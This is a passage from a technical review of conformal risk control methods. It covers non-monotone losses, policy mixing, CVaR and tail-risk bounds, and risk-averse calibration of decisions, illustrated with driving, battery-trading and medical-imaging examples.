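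Without monotonicity, the third step of the proof fails because the chosen setting, though still at least $\lambda^*$, may have a larger loss than $\lambda^*$ does. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then be arbitrarily close to $B$, whatever the limit.

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, trace the failure to selection by luck. In the counterexample they analyse, every setting but the last has the same true expected loss $p$, which is above the limit, and the last has none. Losses at different settings are independent. If $q$ is the chance that one bad setting looks acceptable in the calibration data, then with $m$ bad settings the expected loss is

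$$p\,\big(1-(1-q)^m\big).$$

With 99 cases, a 5% limit and $p=10\%$, a bad setting passes if it has at most four losses, so $q$ is about 2.5%. With 10 bad settings, the expected loss is 2.3%, still within the limit. With 100, it is 9.2%, because CRC almost always selects a bad setting that passed by chance. A real planner is less erratic, since margins of 0.80 and 0.81 m usually produce nearly the same drive, but the example shows why a long list of candidate settings is risky.

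A simple repair replaces each loss with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. In the example with the van, the loss at 0.5 m becomes 0.4 m, because that is the loss at 0.8 m. The new losses never rise as the setting becomes more cautious, so the theorem applies again. But if most scenes have a high loss at some margin, nearly every less cautious setting gets that high loss too, and the rule chooses a setting so cautious that the vehicle barely moves. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore recommend this repair only for losses that are almost monotone.

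### Guarantees for non-monotone losses

Three papers from 2026 replace monotonicity with other assumptions. Aldirawi and colleagues keep the CRC rule but restrict it to a finite list of $m$ settings. They require independent calibration cases and a last setting whose expected loss is at most $\alpha$, which is a milder condition than requiring this in every single case. The expected loss at the chosen setting is then at most $\alpha+D$, where

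$$D = B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m)}{2n}}+\frac{B}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2m)}} .$$

The excess is of order $\sqrt{\ln m/n}$. With $B=1$ and 100 settings, $D$ is 0.056 for 1,000 cases and 0.018 for 10,000. Doubling the number of settings raises $D$ for 1,000 cases only to 0.061. To keep the expected loss below $\alpha$ itself, the engineer runs the rule with the stricter limit $\alpha-D$, which the last setting must also meet. For $\alpha=0.01$, the rule needs about 32,000 cases before it can accept any setting but the last, compared with 99 for a monotone loss. Aldirawi and colleagues also show that some distributions produce an excess of this order under the CRC rule, though a different selection rule might do better.

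The excess can shrink faster if no single case has much influence. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) compares the procedure run on $n$ cases with a reference procedure run on all $n+1$. If the real procedure's expected loss is at most $s$ higher than the reference's, and the reference keeps its expected loss below $\alpha-s$, then the real procedure keeps its expected loss below $\alpha$. For monotone losses, CRC has $s=0$, which recovers the original theorem. For bounded losses in general, the excess again shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ if the cases are independent, the list of settings is finite, and the last setting has no loss.

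For smooth losses, the excess shrinks as $1/n$. Suppose no loss changes by more than $K$ per unit of $\lambda$, and the average loss falls through the limit with a slope of at least $g$ and is clearly above the limit at all smaller settings. The excess is then at most $K/(g(n+1))$. For example, the bound is 0.01 with 999 cases if losses lie between 0 and 1 and change by at most 1 per metre, and the average falls by 0.1 per metre. That is much lower than 0.056, but the smoothness assumption often fails for planners. A tiny increase in the margin can switch the optimiser from passing in front of a pedestrian to passing behind, which makes the loss jump. The loss also jumps when an image classifier declines to answer below a confidence threshold, because each case's loss changes abruptly as the threshold passes that case's confidence. For the classifier, Angelopoulos derives a separate bound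 that depends on how many places in the confidence ranking the threshold moves when one case is left out.

The generalised CRC in *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) changes the direction of the search. It starts at the most cautious setting, moves towards bolder ones and stops before the adjusted average loss first exceeds the limit. In the counterexample with 100 bad settings, this search leaves the safe setting only if the adjacent one looks acceptable by luck. The chance of that is 2.5%, so the expected loss is about 0.25% instead of 9.2%. The direction alone isn't enough for a general proof, however. The guarantee is that the expected loss is at most $\alpha+K\varepsilon$, where $K$ again limits how fast the losses change and $\varepsilon$ limits how far the chosen setting moves, on average, when one calibration case replaces another.

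One test of generalised CRC used a language model's answers to medical questions. The procedure discards claims with low confidence, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false, which can go up or down as the threshold rises. Over 25 random splits, generalised CRC kept this share at or below every limit tested. It retained at least as many true claims as CRC with the worst-case repair, which adjusts every loss curve separately instead of only the average.

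### Starting from a policy that is already safe

Conformal Policy Control itself, the main method in the paper by Prinster and colleagues, applies the caution parameter to the agent's behaviour and leaves the loss alone. A policy here is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The method assumes a safe policy $\pi_0$ whose expected loss is already within the limit, and a new policy $\pi$ that performs better but may be dangerous. It mixes them by capping how much more likely an action may become:

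$$\pi_c(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\big(\pi(a\mid x),\;c\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big).$$

A very small cap $c$ gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy. Suppose that at one kind of crossing the safe policy brakes 90% of the time and proceeds 10%, while the new policy brakes 20% of the time and proceeds 80%. With $c=2$, both terms are 0.2, so the mixed policy brakes half the time and proceeds half the time.

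The only calibration data come from earlier policies, which proceeded less often. The method therefore weights each recorded loss by how much more or less likely the mixed policy is to take the recorded action. With data from the safe policy, a case in which the car proceeded gets a weight of $0.5/0.1=5$, and a case in which it braked gets about 0.56. The search starts from the smallest cap and stops before the weighted average, including $B$ at the largest possible weight, first exceeds the limit:

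$$\frac{\sum_i w_iL_i + w_{\max}B}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\max}}\;\le\;\alpha .$$

The weights raise the minimum sample size. If every scene were like this crossing, with $B=1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the minimum would be about 495 cases instead of 99. Over a drive with ten such choices in a row, the weights multiply, and the largest would be $5^{10}$, nearly ten million. Capping the ratio for the whole drive prevents this but keeps the car close to its old behaviour.

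The method guarantees an expected loss of at most $\alpha+\max(\alpha,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ limits the average relative change in the cap when one calibration case replaces another. Unlike generalised CRC, it needs smoothness only in the agent's own policy, which the cap enforces, so it doesn't have to assume that the world responds smoothly. But the added term can still be large relative to a strict limit. With $B=1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, an average change of 1% in the cap adds 0.0099, which nearly doubles the limit.

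A vehicle's standard MPC planner outputs one action rather than a probability for each possible action, so its designers would have to make its choices partly random before they could form the ratio. The kinds of scene must also stay the same when the policy changes. Because the exact weights take too much computation, Prinster and colleagues approximate them.

The experiments tested the method on choosing training data and designing molecule-like sequences, and none involved a vehicle or aircraft. In the sequence task, more than 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals eventually violated the constraints. The method kept violations near the chosen limit, and with limits above 60% it found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer trials. A 60% limit is reasonable for a laboratory search, but results at that level are not evidence that the method works with limits of 1%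 or less on the road.

### The average over calibration sets and the one in use

All these guarantees, like that of ordinary conformal prediction, hold on average over calibration sets. A manufacturer that calibrates once and installs the same margin in 100,000 cars depends on a single set. If that set yields too small a margin, every car has the same fault.

Bates and colleagues had addressed this in 2021 with Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets. For each setting, the engineer computes an upper confidence bound on the true expected loss, which is the calibration average plus an allowance for sampling error. The engineer then picks the smallest setting for which the bound is below $\alpha$ at that setting and at every more cautious one. With confidence $1-\delta$, the true expected loss at the chosen setting is below $\alpha$. For the remaining share $\delta$ of calibration sets, the method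 guarantees no limit below $B$. Like CRC, it requires a monotone loss.

Learn Then Test drops that requirement. *TRACE-CRC* (2026), which applies CRC to forecasts of radio channels, describes it as turning calibration into a multiple-testing problem. For each candidate setting, the engineer tests the hypothesis that the expected loss exceeds the limit and keeps only the settings for which the data reject it. Testing 100 settings makes it more likely that at least one unsafe setting passes by chance, so the simplest version divides the permitted error $\delta$ by 100. Yeh and colleagues note that such corrections typically make the bounds looser.

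The table gives the fewest independent cases each method needs to be able to accept a setting other than the most cautious one, for $B=1$ and $\alpha=0.01$. The figures for the two high-probability methods assume $\delta=5\%$ and the most favourable data, in which no case has any loss. If the true expected loss were above 1%, the chance of seeing no loss in $n$ cases would be at most $0.99^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n=299$.

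| Method | Monotone loss required | Guarantee | Fewest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRC | yes | on average over calibration sets | 99 |
| Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets | yes | for 95% of calibration sets | 299 |
| Learn Then Test, 100 settings | no | for 95% of calibration sets | 757 |
| CRC on a list of 100 settings, limit reduced by $D$ | no | on average over calibration sets | about 32,000 |

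In the last row, the weaker type of guarantee needs far more data because the formula for $D$ uses Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the range of the losses but not on how rarely they occur. Aldirawi and colleagues acknowledge this and give a tighter version that uses the variance. A designer could also run Learn Then Test with a limit of 0.005 and $\delta=0.005$. The expected loss is then at most $0.005+0.005\times1=0.01$ on average, and the minimum is about 2,000 cases. Learn Then Test therefore currently needs less data when the limit is strict and the loss is non-monotone. With looser limits, it can be the worse choice. In the medical test by Prinster and colleagues, it was more conservative than generalised CRC and retained fewer true claims at many of the limits.

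### Expected loss inside the controller

*Forking Uncertainties* (Zecchin, Park and Simeone, 2024) applies CRC to model predictive control, starting from predictions with several distinct outcomes. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb may cross or wait, and a single disc around the average prediction has to cover both positions and the ground between them. If the two positions are 4 m apart and each is predicted to within 0.5 m, the single disc needs a radius of 2.5 m and covers about 20 square metres, while two separate discs of radius 0.5 m cover about 1.6 square metres in total.

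The method of Zecchin and colleagues draws several trajectories from a probabilistic sequence model and builds the predicted region from them. CRC then calibrates the region, so the designer can limit a loss other than miscoverage. Their controller uses these regions to keep an average measure of safety or quality within a limit. It can work in open loop, fixing the whole sequence of actions at the start, or in closed loop, responding to new observations. King's College London (2023) illustrates the idea with a drone that plans its path while tracking a moving object. Closed-loop operation is harder for any method that calibrates in advance, because each action affects what happens next. Conformal Decision Theory instead adjusts the caution parameter while the system runs.

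In all of their wireless networking experiments, Zecchin and colleagues found that their regions were more informative than those of earlier methods and that the resulting controllers met their safety constraints with higher returns. This is evidence that expected-loss control can work inside MPC without making the controller too cautious to be useful. But networking is a favourable setting, because a network controller makes many decisions with small losses, which an average describes well. An average is less suitable for driving, because a car that exceeds its loss limit in one drive may not have another drive to bring the average down.

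## How is the average of the worst outcomes kept below a limit?

Engineers can limit CVaR, the average of the worst losses, by rewriting it as the expected value of a different loss and applying CRC to that loss. This keeps CRC's finite-sample guarantee. But it needs about ten times as much data as limiting expected loss to the same value if CVaR averages the worst tenth of outcomes, and about a hundred times as much if it averages the worst hundredth.

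### Why the CRC proof doesn't apply directly

The last step of the CRC proof uses a property of averages. If the new case's expected loss is at most $\alpha$ for every collection of $n+1$ loss curves, it is also at most $\alpha$ over all collections together. CVaR lacks this property. In the earlier replanning example, the plan met its CVaR limit in each of two situations but exceeded it over the two combined, because more of the tail came from the situation with the higher losses. Similarly, the CVaR could be exactly $\alpha$ for every collection but exceed $\alpha$ overall.

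### Turning a tail average into an expected loss

Yeh and colleagues get around this with Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which defines CVaR as a minimum over a threshold $t$. At any one fixed $t$, the quantity being minimised is an ordinary expected value. So the engineer fixes $t$ in advance and replaces each loss with

$$\tilde L_i(\lambda) = t + \frac{\max(L_i(\lambda)-t,\,0)}{1-\beta}.$$

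For CVaR at 90%, this counts every loss below $t$ as $t$ and multiplies any excess above $t$ by ten. If the original loss never rises with $\lambda$, neither does the new one. Its maximum is $\tilde B = t+(B-t)/(1-\beta)$. CRC then chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{\tilde L_1(\lambda)+\dots+\tilde L_n(\lambda)+\tilde B}{n+1}\le\alpha .$$

The proof takes one line:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta\big(L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big]\;\le\;\alpha .$$

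The first inequality holds because no fixed $t$ gives a value below CVaR, and the second follows from applying the CRC theorem to the new losses.

Any $t$ gives a valid guarantee, but a poor choice makes the margin wider than necessary. The best value is usually near the VaR, and at $t=\alpha$ the rule allows no loss above $t$. The engineer has to choose $t$ on separate data, because trying many thresholds on the calibration set and keeping the most favourable one would make the average look better than it is. Yeh and colleagues suggest using the training set and picking the $t$ that permits the least cautious setting on that data.

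The same argument covers every OCE. The loss becomes $t+\phi(L_i(\lambda)-t)$, which still never rises with $\lambda$ because $\phi$ never decreases. Setting $\phi(x)=x$ gives ordinary CRC. A steeper $\phi$ requires more data. With a maximum loss of 2 m and 999 cases with no loss, the lowest entropic risk the rule can certify is 0.006 m for $\gamma=1$ per metre and 0.63 m for $\gamma=5$ per metre. The Wang measure isn't an OCE, so the theorem doesn't cover it, though Eom and Ersal have developed a conformal method for spectral measures in vehicles.

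### When does a tail limit differ from a limit on expected loss?

If losses are never negative and $t=0$, the rule is CRC with the stricter limit $(1-\beta)\alpha$. In the earlier example of 99 pedestrians, limiting the 90% CVaR to 0.3 m with $t=0$ gives the same margin as limiting the expected loss to 0.03 m.

If at most one run in ten has any loss, the worst tenth contains all the losses, so CVaR at 90% is exactly ten times the expected loss, as it was for systems A and B. A CVaR limit therefore can't distinguish frequent mild crashes from rare severe ones with the same expected loss if both kinds happen in a smaller share of runs than the tail covers. To distinguish them when crashes happen once in 1,000 drives, the designer would need a level above 99.9%.

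CVaR is useful when small losses are common, and the choice of $t$ then matters too. Suppose a car falls 0.2 m short of the desired clearance in every run, and the limit on CVaR at 90% is 0.3 m. With $t=0$, each new loss is 2 m, so the rule rejects the setting even though its true CVaR is only 0.2 m. With $t=0.2$ m, each new loss is 0.2 m, and the rule accepts the setting if there are enough cases.

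### A test on battery trading

Yeh and colleagues tested CVaR control on a battery that buys and sells electricity. A neural network predicts the next day's hourly prices, and an optimiser plans when to charge and discharge. Calibration scales the whole plan by a factor between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the battery idle. The loss is the money lost in a day, which is negative on profitable days. The data covered 2,189 days, including days with extreme prices that earlier work on the same data had dropped. Each of ten random splits used about 610 days for calibration.

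Scaling back the plan reduces the loss on a bad day but also the profit on a good one, and a smaller profit counts as a higher loss. Yeh and colleagues prove that the CVaR guarantee still holds when some losses rise with caution, provided each loss moves in only one direction and none exceeds $t$ at the most cautious setting. A loss that rises with caution is largest at that setting, so it never exceeds $t$, and the new loss is constant.

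The table gives the averages over the ten splits. The gain is the profit minus penalties for hard use of the battery and for moving far from half charge.

| Limit on CVaR | Level | CVaR on test days | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 3.9 | 21.3 |
| 5 | 95% | 4.0 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 99% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 90% | 7.0 | 35.6 |
| 10 | 95% | 8.1 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 99% | 6.6 | 9.0 |

The average CVaR was 19% to 34% below the limit in every case. At 90% and 95%, the chosen threshold $t$ was 0 or close to it, so the method was effectively limiting the average daily loss, with profitable days counted as 0. A limit of 5 at 90% and a limit of 10 at 95% both allow an average loss of 0.5, and their gains were almost the same, at 21.3 and 21.5. The threshold mattered more at 99%, where a limit of 10 with a $t$ of about 4 gave a gain of 9.0. With $t=0$, that limit would be equivalent to a limit of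 2 at 95%, which gave a gain of 4.3.

Yeh and colleagues conclude that the results are not very sensitive to $t$, which is true for small changes. Part of this stability is automatic, because changing a threshold of 0 by 50% leaves it at 0. But when they raised $t$ by 2 with a limit of 2, the gain at 90% fell from 8.6 to 0.7.

The maximum loss is a weaker point. The paper sets it at 100 times the scaling factor because no day in the training and validation data had lost more. The guarantee therefore depends on no future day being worse, a bold assumption about electricity prices. The maximum also restricts the plan heavily. At the 99% level with a limit of 2, the rule can't accept a scaling factor above about 12%, even if no calibration day loses money.

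### Training the predictor with the limit in mind

Engineers normally calibrate after training, so training doesn't account for which prediction errors force the most caution. Conformal Risk Training includes calibration in training. It splits each batch in two, calibrates $\lambda$ on one half and measures performance with that $\lambda$ on the other. It then adjusts the network's weights to improve performance, accounting for how $\lambda$ changes with them. It calibrates the final $\lambda$ on fresh data, so the guarantee still holds.

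In the battery test, this training raised the average gain by between 7.2% and 22.6% compared with calibrating the original network. Yeh and colleagues also tried the training on the polyp images from the earlier CRC test, with a limit on the expected share of polyp pixels missed. At a limit of 1%, the share of healthy pixels wrongly marked as polyp fell from 84% to 47%. A trajectory predictor trained this way might become more accurate in the scenes that set the margin and somewhat less accurate in others.

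### What a narrower tail costs in data

For expected loss, CRC adds an allowance of $B/(n+1)$ for the unseen case. For CVaR the allowance is

$$\frac{\tilde B}{n+1}=\frac{1}{n+1}\left(t+\frac{B-t}{1-\beta}\right).$$

The table shows its size for $B=1$ and $t=0.2$. The last column gives the smallest limit the rule could meet if no calibration case had a loss above $t$.

| CVaR level | Cases | Allowance | Smallest limit met |
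|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 999 | 0.0082 | 0.208 |
| 99% | 999 | 0.080 | 0.28 |
| 99% | 99 | 0.80 | 1.0 |

With 99 cases and the new one, the worst hundredth is a single case, and the rule assigns it the maximum loss of 1. No limit below 1 can therefore be certified, even if all 99 recorded losses are zero. With 999 cases and the new one, the worst hundredth contains ten cases. If the limit is 0.3 and $t$ is 0.2, the recorded excesses above $t$ may then total only 0.2, which a single loss of 0.4 would use up. At the 90% level, where the average covers the worst tenth, they could total 9.2.

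The minimum sample is smallest with $t=0$, where it is

$$n\ge\frac{B}{(1-\beta)\,\alpha}-1 .$$

For $B=1$ and a limit of 0.01, this means 999 cases at 90% and 9,999 at 99%, compared with 99 for expected loss.

### What does the limit mean when the margin is random?

Like CRC's guarantee, this one is marginal. It limits the CVaR of the loss over calibration sets and new drives together. If many manufacturers each calibrated on their own data and then made one drive, a guarantee on CVaR at 90% would mean that the worst tenth of all those drives had an average loss of at most $\alpha$.

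A manufacturer is more interested in the CVaR of its own cars. Each calibration set $D$ gives a margin, and that margin has its own CVaR over new drives. The average of these CVaRs is also at most $\alpha$:

$$\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\min_t g_D(t)\Big]\;\le\;\min_t\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[g_D(t)\big]\;\le\;\alpha,\qquad g_D(t)=t+\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-t,0)\mid D\big]}{1-\beta}.$$

The left side uses the best threshold for each calibration set, while the joint CVaR in the middle uses one threshold for all of them, so its minimum can't be lower than the left side. This property is called concavity, meaning that the CVaR of a mixture of distributions is at least the average of their CVaRs. A limit on the joint CVaR is therefore a stronger guarantee than the same limit on the average CVaR.

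Neither limits the CVaR for every calibration set. Suppose nine sets in ten give a margin that prevents all losses, while the tenth gives a margin under which 20% of drives have the maximum loss of 1. Over all sets, 2% of drives have that loss, so the joint CVaR at 90% is 0.2, and the average of the individual CVaRs is 0.1. Both meet a limit of 0.2, but the one manufacturer in ten with the bad set sells cars with a CVaR of 1, the highest possible.

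For non-negative losses, Markov's inequality limits the share of calibration sets with a CVaR of at least $x$ to $\alpha/x$. For example, setting $\alpha=0.01$ keeps the 90% CVaR below 0.2 for at least 95% of sets, but requires at least 999 calibration cases when $B=1$.

### Limits that hold for most calibration sets

A high-probability method can reach the same goal with less data. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) bounds the CVaR using a pessimistic version of the whole loss distribution. The method sorts the $n$ calibration losses and calculates, for each one, a lower bound on the share of future losses at or below it. All these bounds hold at once with confidence $1-\delta$. The method then constructs the distribution with the largest losses the bounds allow, assigning any probability left above the largest calibration loss to the maximum possible loss, and computes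 its CVaR. When the bounds hold, every quantile of this distribution is at least as large as the true quantile, so its CVaR is an upper bound on the true CVaR.

The bound on CVaR depends on how tightly the method bounds the share of cases with large losses. With 1,000 independent loss-free cases, a maximum possible loss of 1 and 95% confidence, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which allows the same error at every quantile, allows up to 3.9% of future cases to have the maximum loss. The bound on CVaR at 90% is then 0.39. A bound based only on the largest recorded loss allows up to 0.3%, which gives 0.03. With this bound, 149 loss-free cases are enough to certify a CVaR below 0.2. Snell and colleagues use a test that is more sensitive in the tail than the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, and they drop the smaller losses, which have no effect on CVaR.

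One pessimistic distribution bounds the expected loss, VaR, CVaR and every spectral measure at the same time, so a regulator can ask for a different measure afterwards without invalidating the guarantee. The losses also don't have to be monotone in $\lambda$, because the engineer can divide $\delta$ by the number of candidate settings, as in Learn Then Test.

However, the bounds are loose. In a test on labelling objects in photographs, the best version guaranteed a CVaR of at most 0.419 when the actual value was 0.207. The standard inequality gave a bound of 1.0, which guarantees nothing. Methods designed for a single measure can give tighter bounds on it. In the same test, the actual expected loss was 0.048, and a specialised method bounded it at 0.055, compared with 0.088 for the best general method.

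*Conformal Tail Risk Control* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), developed for language models, gives tighter bounds. It estimates the risk measure with a weighted sum of the sorted losses and adds a correction for sampling error. The correction relies on the sum being approximately normal, which is guaranteed only as the calibration set grows without limit. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) extends CVaR control to data that change during operation.

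Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, compared both approaches with their own method. They used 200 calibration cases, a limit of 0.4 on CVaR at 80% and a confidence target of 90%. On images and text, Quantile Risk Control met the limit in every trial, but its average CVaRs were only about 0.03 to 0.08. Conformal Tail Risk Control met the limit in about 84% of trials, short of the 90% target.

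That shortfall is probably smaller than it looks. Shi and colleagues checked each limit on a test set of 500 cases, whose CVaR differs by chance from that of the whole distribution. By a rough calculation that assumes normal errors, a method that kept the true CVaR below the limit for exactly 90% of calibration sets would pass this check about 86% of the time.

Their own method met the limit in 92.5% to 95.9% of trials. It extends the rank argument behind conformal prediction from one new case to $m$. The sorted calibration losses divide the possible range into $n+1$ intervals, and every way of distributing $m$ new cases among the intervals is equally likely. The method draws many of these allocations at random, rounds each new loss up to the top of its interval, computes the CVaR of each allocation, and takes the value that 90% of the CVaRs don't exceed. The guarantee applies to the CVaR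 of those $m$ cases, so $m$ has to suit the intended use. With $m=1$, the CVaR is just the single loss and no longer measures the tail.

*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) gives a high-probability guarantee for bounded OCE penalties. It uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the expected new loss at every threshold in a list of candidates at once, so the same calibration data can be used to choose $t$. In a simulated radio-beam task with 12,000 calibration cases, 30 thresholds and a tail of 20%, the allowance for sampling error is up to 0.08, about a third of the limit of 0.25. With a tail of 1%, it could be 1.6, more than the maximum loss of 1. The method met its limit in all 500 trials, while a baseline designed around VaR exceeded it in 53.4%. But the trials redrew only the test data, so they don't show how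 often the method would fail with other calibration sets.

### Carrying the methods over to planning

Researchers have tested these methods mainly on images, text, radio links and a battery. To use them in a planner, an engineer first needs a severity scale with a maximum. It is safer to derive that maximum from physics than from past data. A 1,500 kg car that never exceeds 50 km/h has at most about 145,000 joules of kinetic energy, which limits the severity of hitting a stationary obstacle. Keeping CVaR at 99% below 1,000 joules then requires at least about 14,500 crash-free drives. At the cautious setting, halving the top speed lowers this minimum to about 3,600 drives.

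The loss must also never rise as $\lambda$ increases, though for CVaR only the part of the loss above $t$ must meet this condition. In the earlier oncoming-van example, the losses were 0, 0.4 and 0 m as the margin grew. With $t=0.4$ m, the new loss is the same at all three margins, and the theorem applies. But the limit on CVaR must then be above 0.4 m, so this helps only if the designer can tolerate intrusions of that size in the tail. For stricter limits, an engineer can test a fixed list of settings with Quantile Risk Control. Testing 100 settings raises the smallest loss-free sample that certifies a CVaR at 90% below 0.2 from 149 cases to 377.

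## When is a coverage guarantee enough for a risk-averse planner?

Coverage is enough when the planner's goal is to reach some level of performance with a chosen probability, regardless of how far it falls short the rest of the time. A well-designed prediction set then contains all the information the planner needs, with the same data requirements as ordinary conformal prediction. If the size of the shortfall matters, the planner also needs information about what can happen outside the set.

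### A level of utility to count on

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, proved the positive half of this answer. They score outcomes by utility, where higher is better, instead of by loss. An agent sees a scene $x$, picks an action $a(x)$ and receives the utility $u(a(x),Y)$, where $Y$ is what then happens. With each action it also states a level $\nu(x)$, called a utility certificate, that it expects to reach. If $\eta$ is the tolerated miscoverage, the certificates must satisfy

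$$P\big(u(a(X),Y)\ge \nu(X)\big)\;\ge\;1-\eta ,$$

and the agent wants the highest average certificate that this condition allows. The goal is a relaxed form of VaR, in which the misses can fall in any scene as long as their overall share stays within $\eta$.

Searching over prediction sets finds a policy as good as the one found by searching over all policies. For any policy that meets the condition, each scene's prediction set can be the outcomes in which the chosen action's utility is at least its certificate. These sets contain the true outcome with probability at least $1-\eta$, and the action's worst utility inside each set is at least the certificate. Conversely, given sets with that coverage, the planner can use the max-min rule, choosing the action whose worst utility inside the set is highest and using that worst utility as the certificate. The action's utility is then at least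 the certificate whenever the set contains the true outcome.

The max-min rule also suits a planner that receives its sets from elsewhere and knows only their coverage. Kiyani and colleagues show that no other rule does better against the least favourable distribution when $\eta$ is below 50%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) links this caution to conformal sets containing no quantitative assessment of risk, so the planner has no basis for weighing the outcomes in a set against one another.

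### Braking, swerving or continuing

The theorem promises only that some collection of sets is good enough, and Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC) is the procedure Kiyani and colleagues propose for finding it. Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian at the kerb and can continue, swerve or brake, with these utilities:

| Action | Pedestrian waits | Steps out | Runs across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10 | 0 | 0 |
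| Swerve | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Brake | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A utility of 0 means a collision. The predictor gives the three outcomes probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% at crossing A, and 60%, 30% and 10% at crossing B, where pedestrians are less attentive. The two crossings are equally common, and $\eta$ is 5%.

1. For each scene, RAC works out the best utility that some action reaches with each possible probability. At A, continuing reaches 10 with probability 90%, swerving reaches 7 with 98%, and braking reaches 4 with certainty. At B the probabilities are 60%, 90% and 100%.
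2. RAC puts a price on coverage, the same in every scene, and picks the action with the highest sum of utility and price times coverage. Moving from continuing to swerving costs 3 points of utility. At B this buys 30 percentage points of coverage, so it pays once the price exceeds $3/0.30=10$. Moving on to braking buys 10 more points and pays above 30. At A, the first move pays only above 37.5.
3. RAC uses the calibration set to find the lowest price at which the sets contain the true outcome often enough. If the predictions are accurate, that price is just above 30. The car then continues at A, with 90% coverage, and brakes at B, with 100%, which averages 95%.
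4. The car applies the max-min rule. At A the set contains only "waits", so the car continues with a certificate of 10. At B the set contains all three outcomes, so it brakes with a certificate of 4.

The average certificate is 7. Requiring 95% at each crossing separately would make the car swerve at A, and the average would fall to 5.5.

With finite data, the third step has to allow for the new case. RAC adds each possible outcome in turn to the calibration data as an extra case, finds the price, and keeps the outcome if the set at that price contains it. Under exchangeability, the certificate then holds with probability at least $1-\eta$ however bad the predictor is, though a bad predictor leads to low certificates. The set-up also assumes that the pedestrian's behaviour doesn't depend on what the car does, as Lindemann and colleagues did for their planner.

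Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on chest X-rays, with four diagnoses and four possible responses. A policy that maximised expected utility under the calibrated probabilities had the highest average utility, but it chose to do nothing for more than 60% of the COVID-19 patients. RAC with $\eta$ at 2% reduced that share to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. In a film recommendation task, RAC with $\eta$ at 5% reduced by three quarters the recommendations of films that the user rated 1 or 2, and lowered average utility by 15%.

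### A risky action behind safe ones

The car in the example meets its 95% target, yet one in ten of its decisions to continue ends in a collision. Braking at B never fails, which offsets the failures at A. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by requiring the certificate to hold with probability $1-\eta$ for each action, among the cases in which the agent takes it. Under that condition the car can't continue at A, so it swerves there, and the average certificate is 5.5.

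Calibrating each action on its own past cases wouldn't work, because changing the sets changes which cases lead to which action. Zhu and colleagues instead give each action its own threshold and fit all the thresholds together, again with the new case included. Their guarantee holds for every action under exchangeability. Unlike the earlier theorem, it doesn't ensure that the policy is the best one, because the method may fall back on a safe default in scenes where a bolder action would have been acceptable.

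On the X-rays, this method was the only one that met the 5% target for every response. It made fewer critical errors than RAC, but its certificates were slightly lower. It recommended quarantine for 2.72% of patients, while the other methods never did. However, neither it nor RAC ruled out much, with sets that contained on average 3.37 and 3.25 of the four diagnoses, respectively. When a set contains all four, the max-min choice is always to order more tests.

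The theory covers a finite list of actions, whereas steering and acceleration are continuous. Zhu and colleagues suggest discretising them, which preserves the guarantee for the resulting list. But a long list may make the planner too cautious. Their upper bound on coverage exceeds the target by $K/((n+1)p)$, where $K$ is the number of actions, $n$ is the number of calibration cases and $p$ is the probability of the action. With 100 manoeuvres, each chosen 1% of the time, it takes about a million calibration cases to bring this bound within one percentage point of the target.

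### What lies outside the set

Checking each action separately still doesn't account for severity. If the collision at A were ten times as bad, RAC would continue anyway, because the collision isn't in the set. RAC's objective is a quantile, and Kiyani and colleagues say they do not address CVaR or other notions of risk aversion.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, keep the sets but minimise expected loss. Suppose the planner knows only that the outcome lies in a set $S$ with probability at least $1-\eta$. Write $\ell^{\text{in}}(a)$ for the largest loss of action $a$ inside the set and $\ell^{\text{out}}(a)$ for the largest outside it. The highest expected loss consistent with that knowledge is

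$$\ell^{\text{in}}(a)+\eta\,\max\big(\ell^{\text{out}}(a)-\ell^{\text{in}}(a),\,0\big).$$

If the worst outcome is outside the set, the least favourable distribution assigns probability $\eta$ to it and the remaining $1-\eta$ to the worst outcome inside the set. When $\eta=0$, the formula reduces to the max-min rule.

Let the loss in the example be 10 minus the utility, except that a collision now has a loss of 200. At A, where the set contains only "waits", continuing scores $0+0.05\times200=10$ and braking scores 6, so the car brakes. It would continue if the collision loss were below 120.

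That threshold is too high for crossing A. The derivation assumes 95% coverage in every scene, but conformal prediction provides it only on average, and at A the set covers 90%. With a collision loss of 100, the formula gives a loss of 5 for continuing, which is lower than the loss for braking, but the true expected loss is 10. Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction (ROCP), the full method of Wang and Dobriban, reduces this problem by also redesigning the sets. It takes the worst possible loss of each action into account when setting the coverage for a scene. In the example, it would add "steps out" to the set at A, and the car would brake. However, ROCP's finite-sample guarantee is only for marginal coverage, so unlike CRC, it doesn't guarantee that the expected loss stays below a stated limit.

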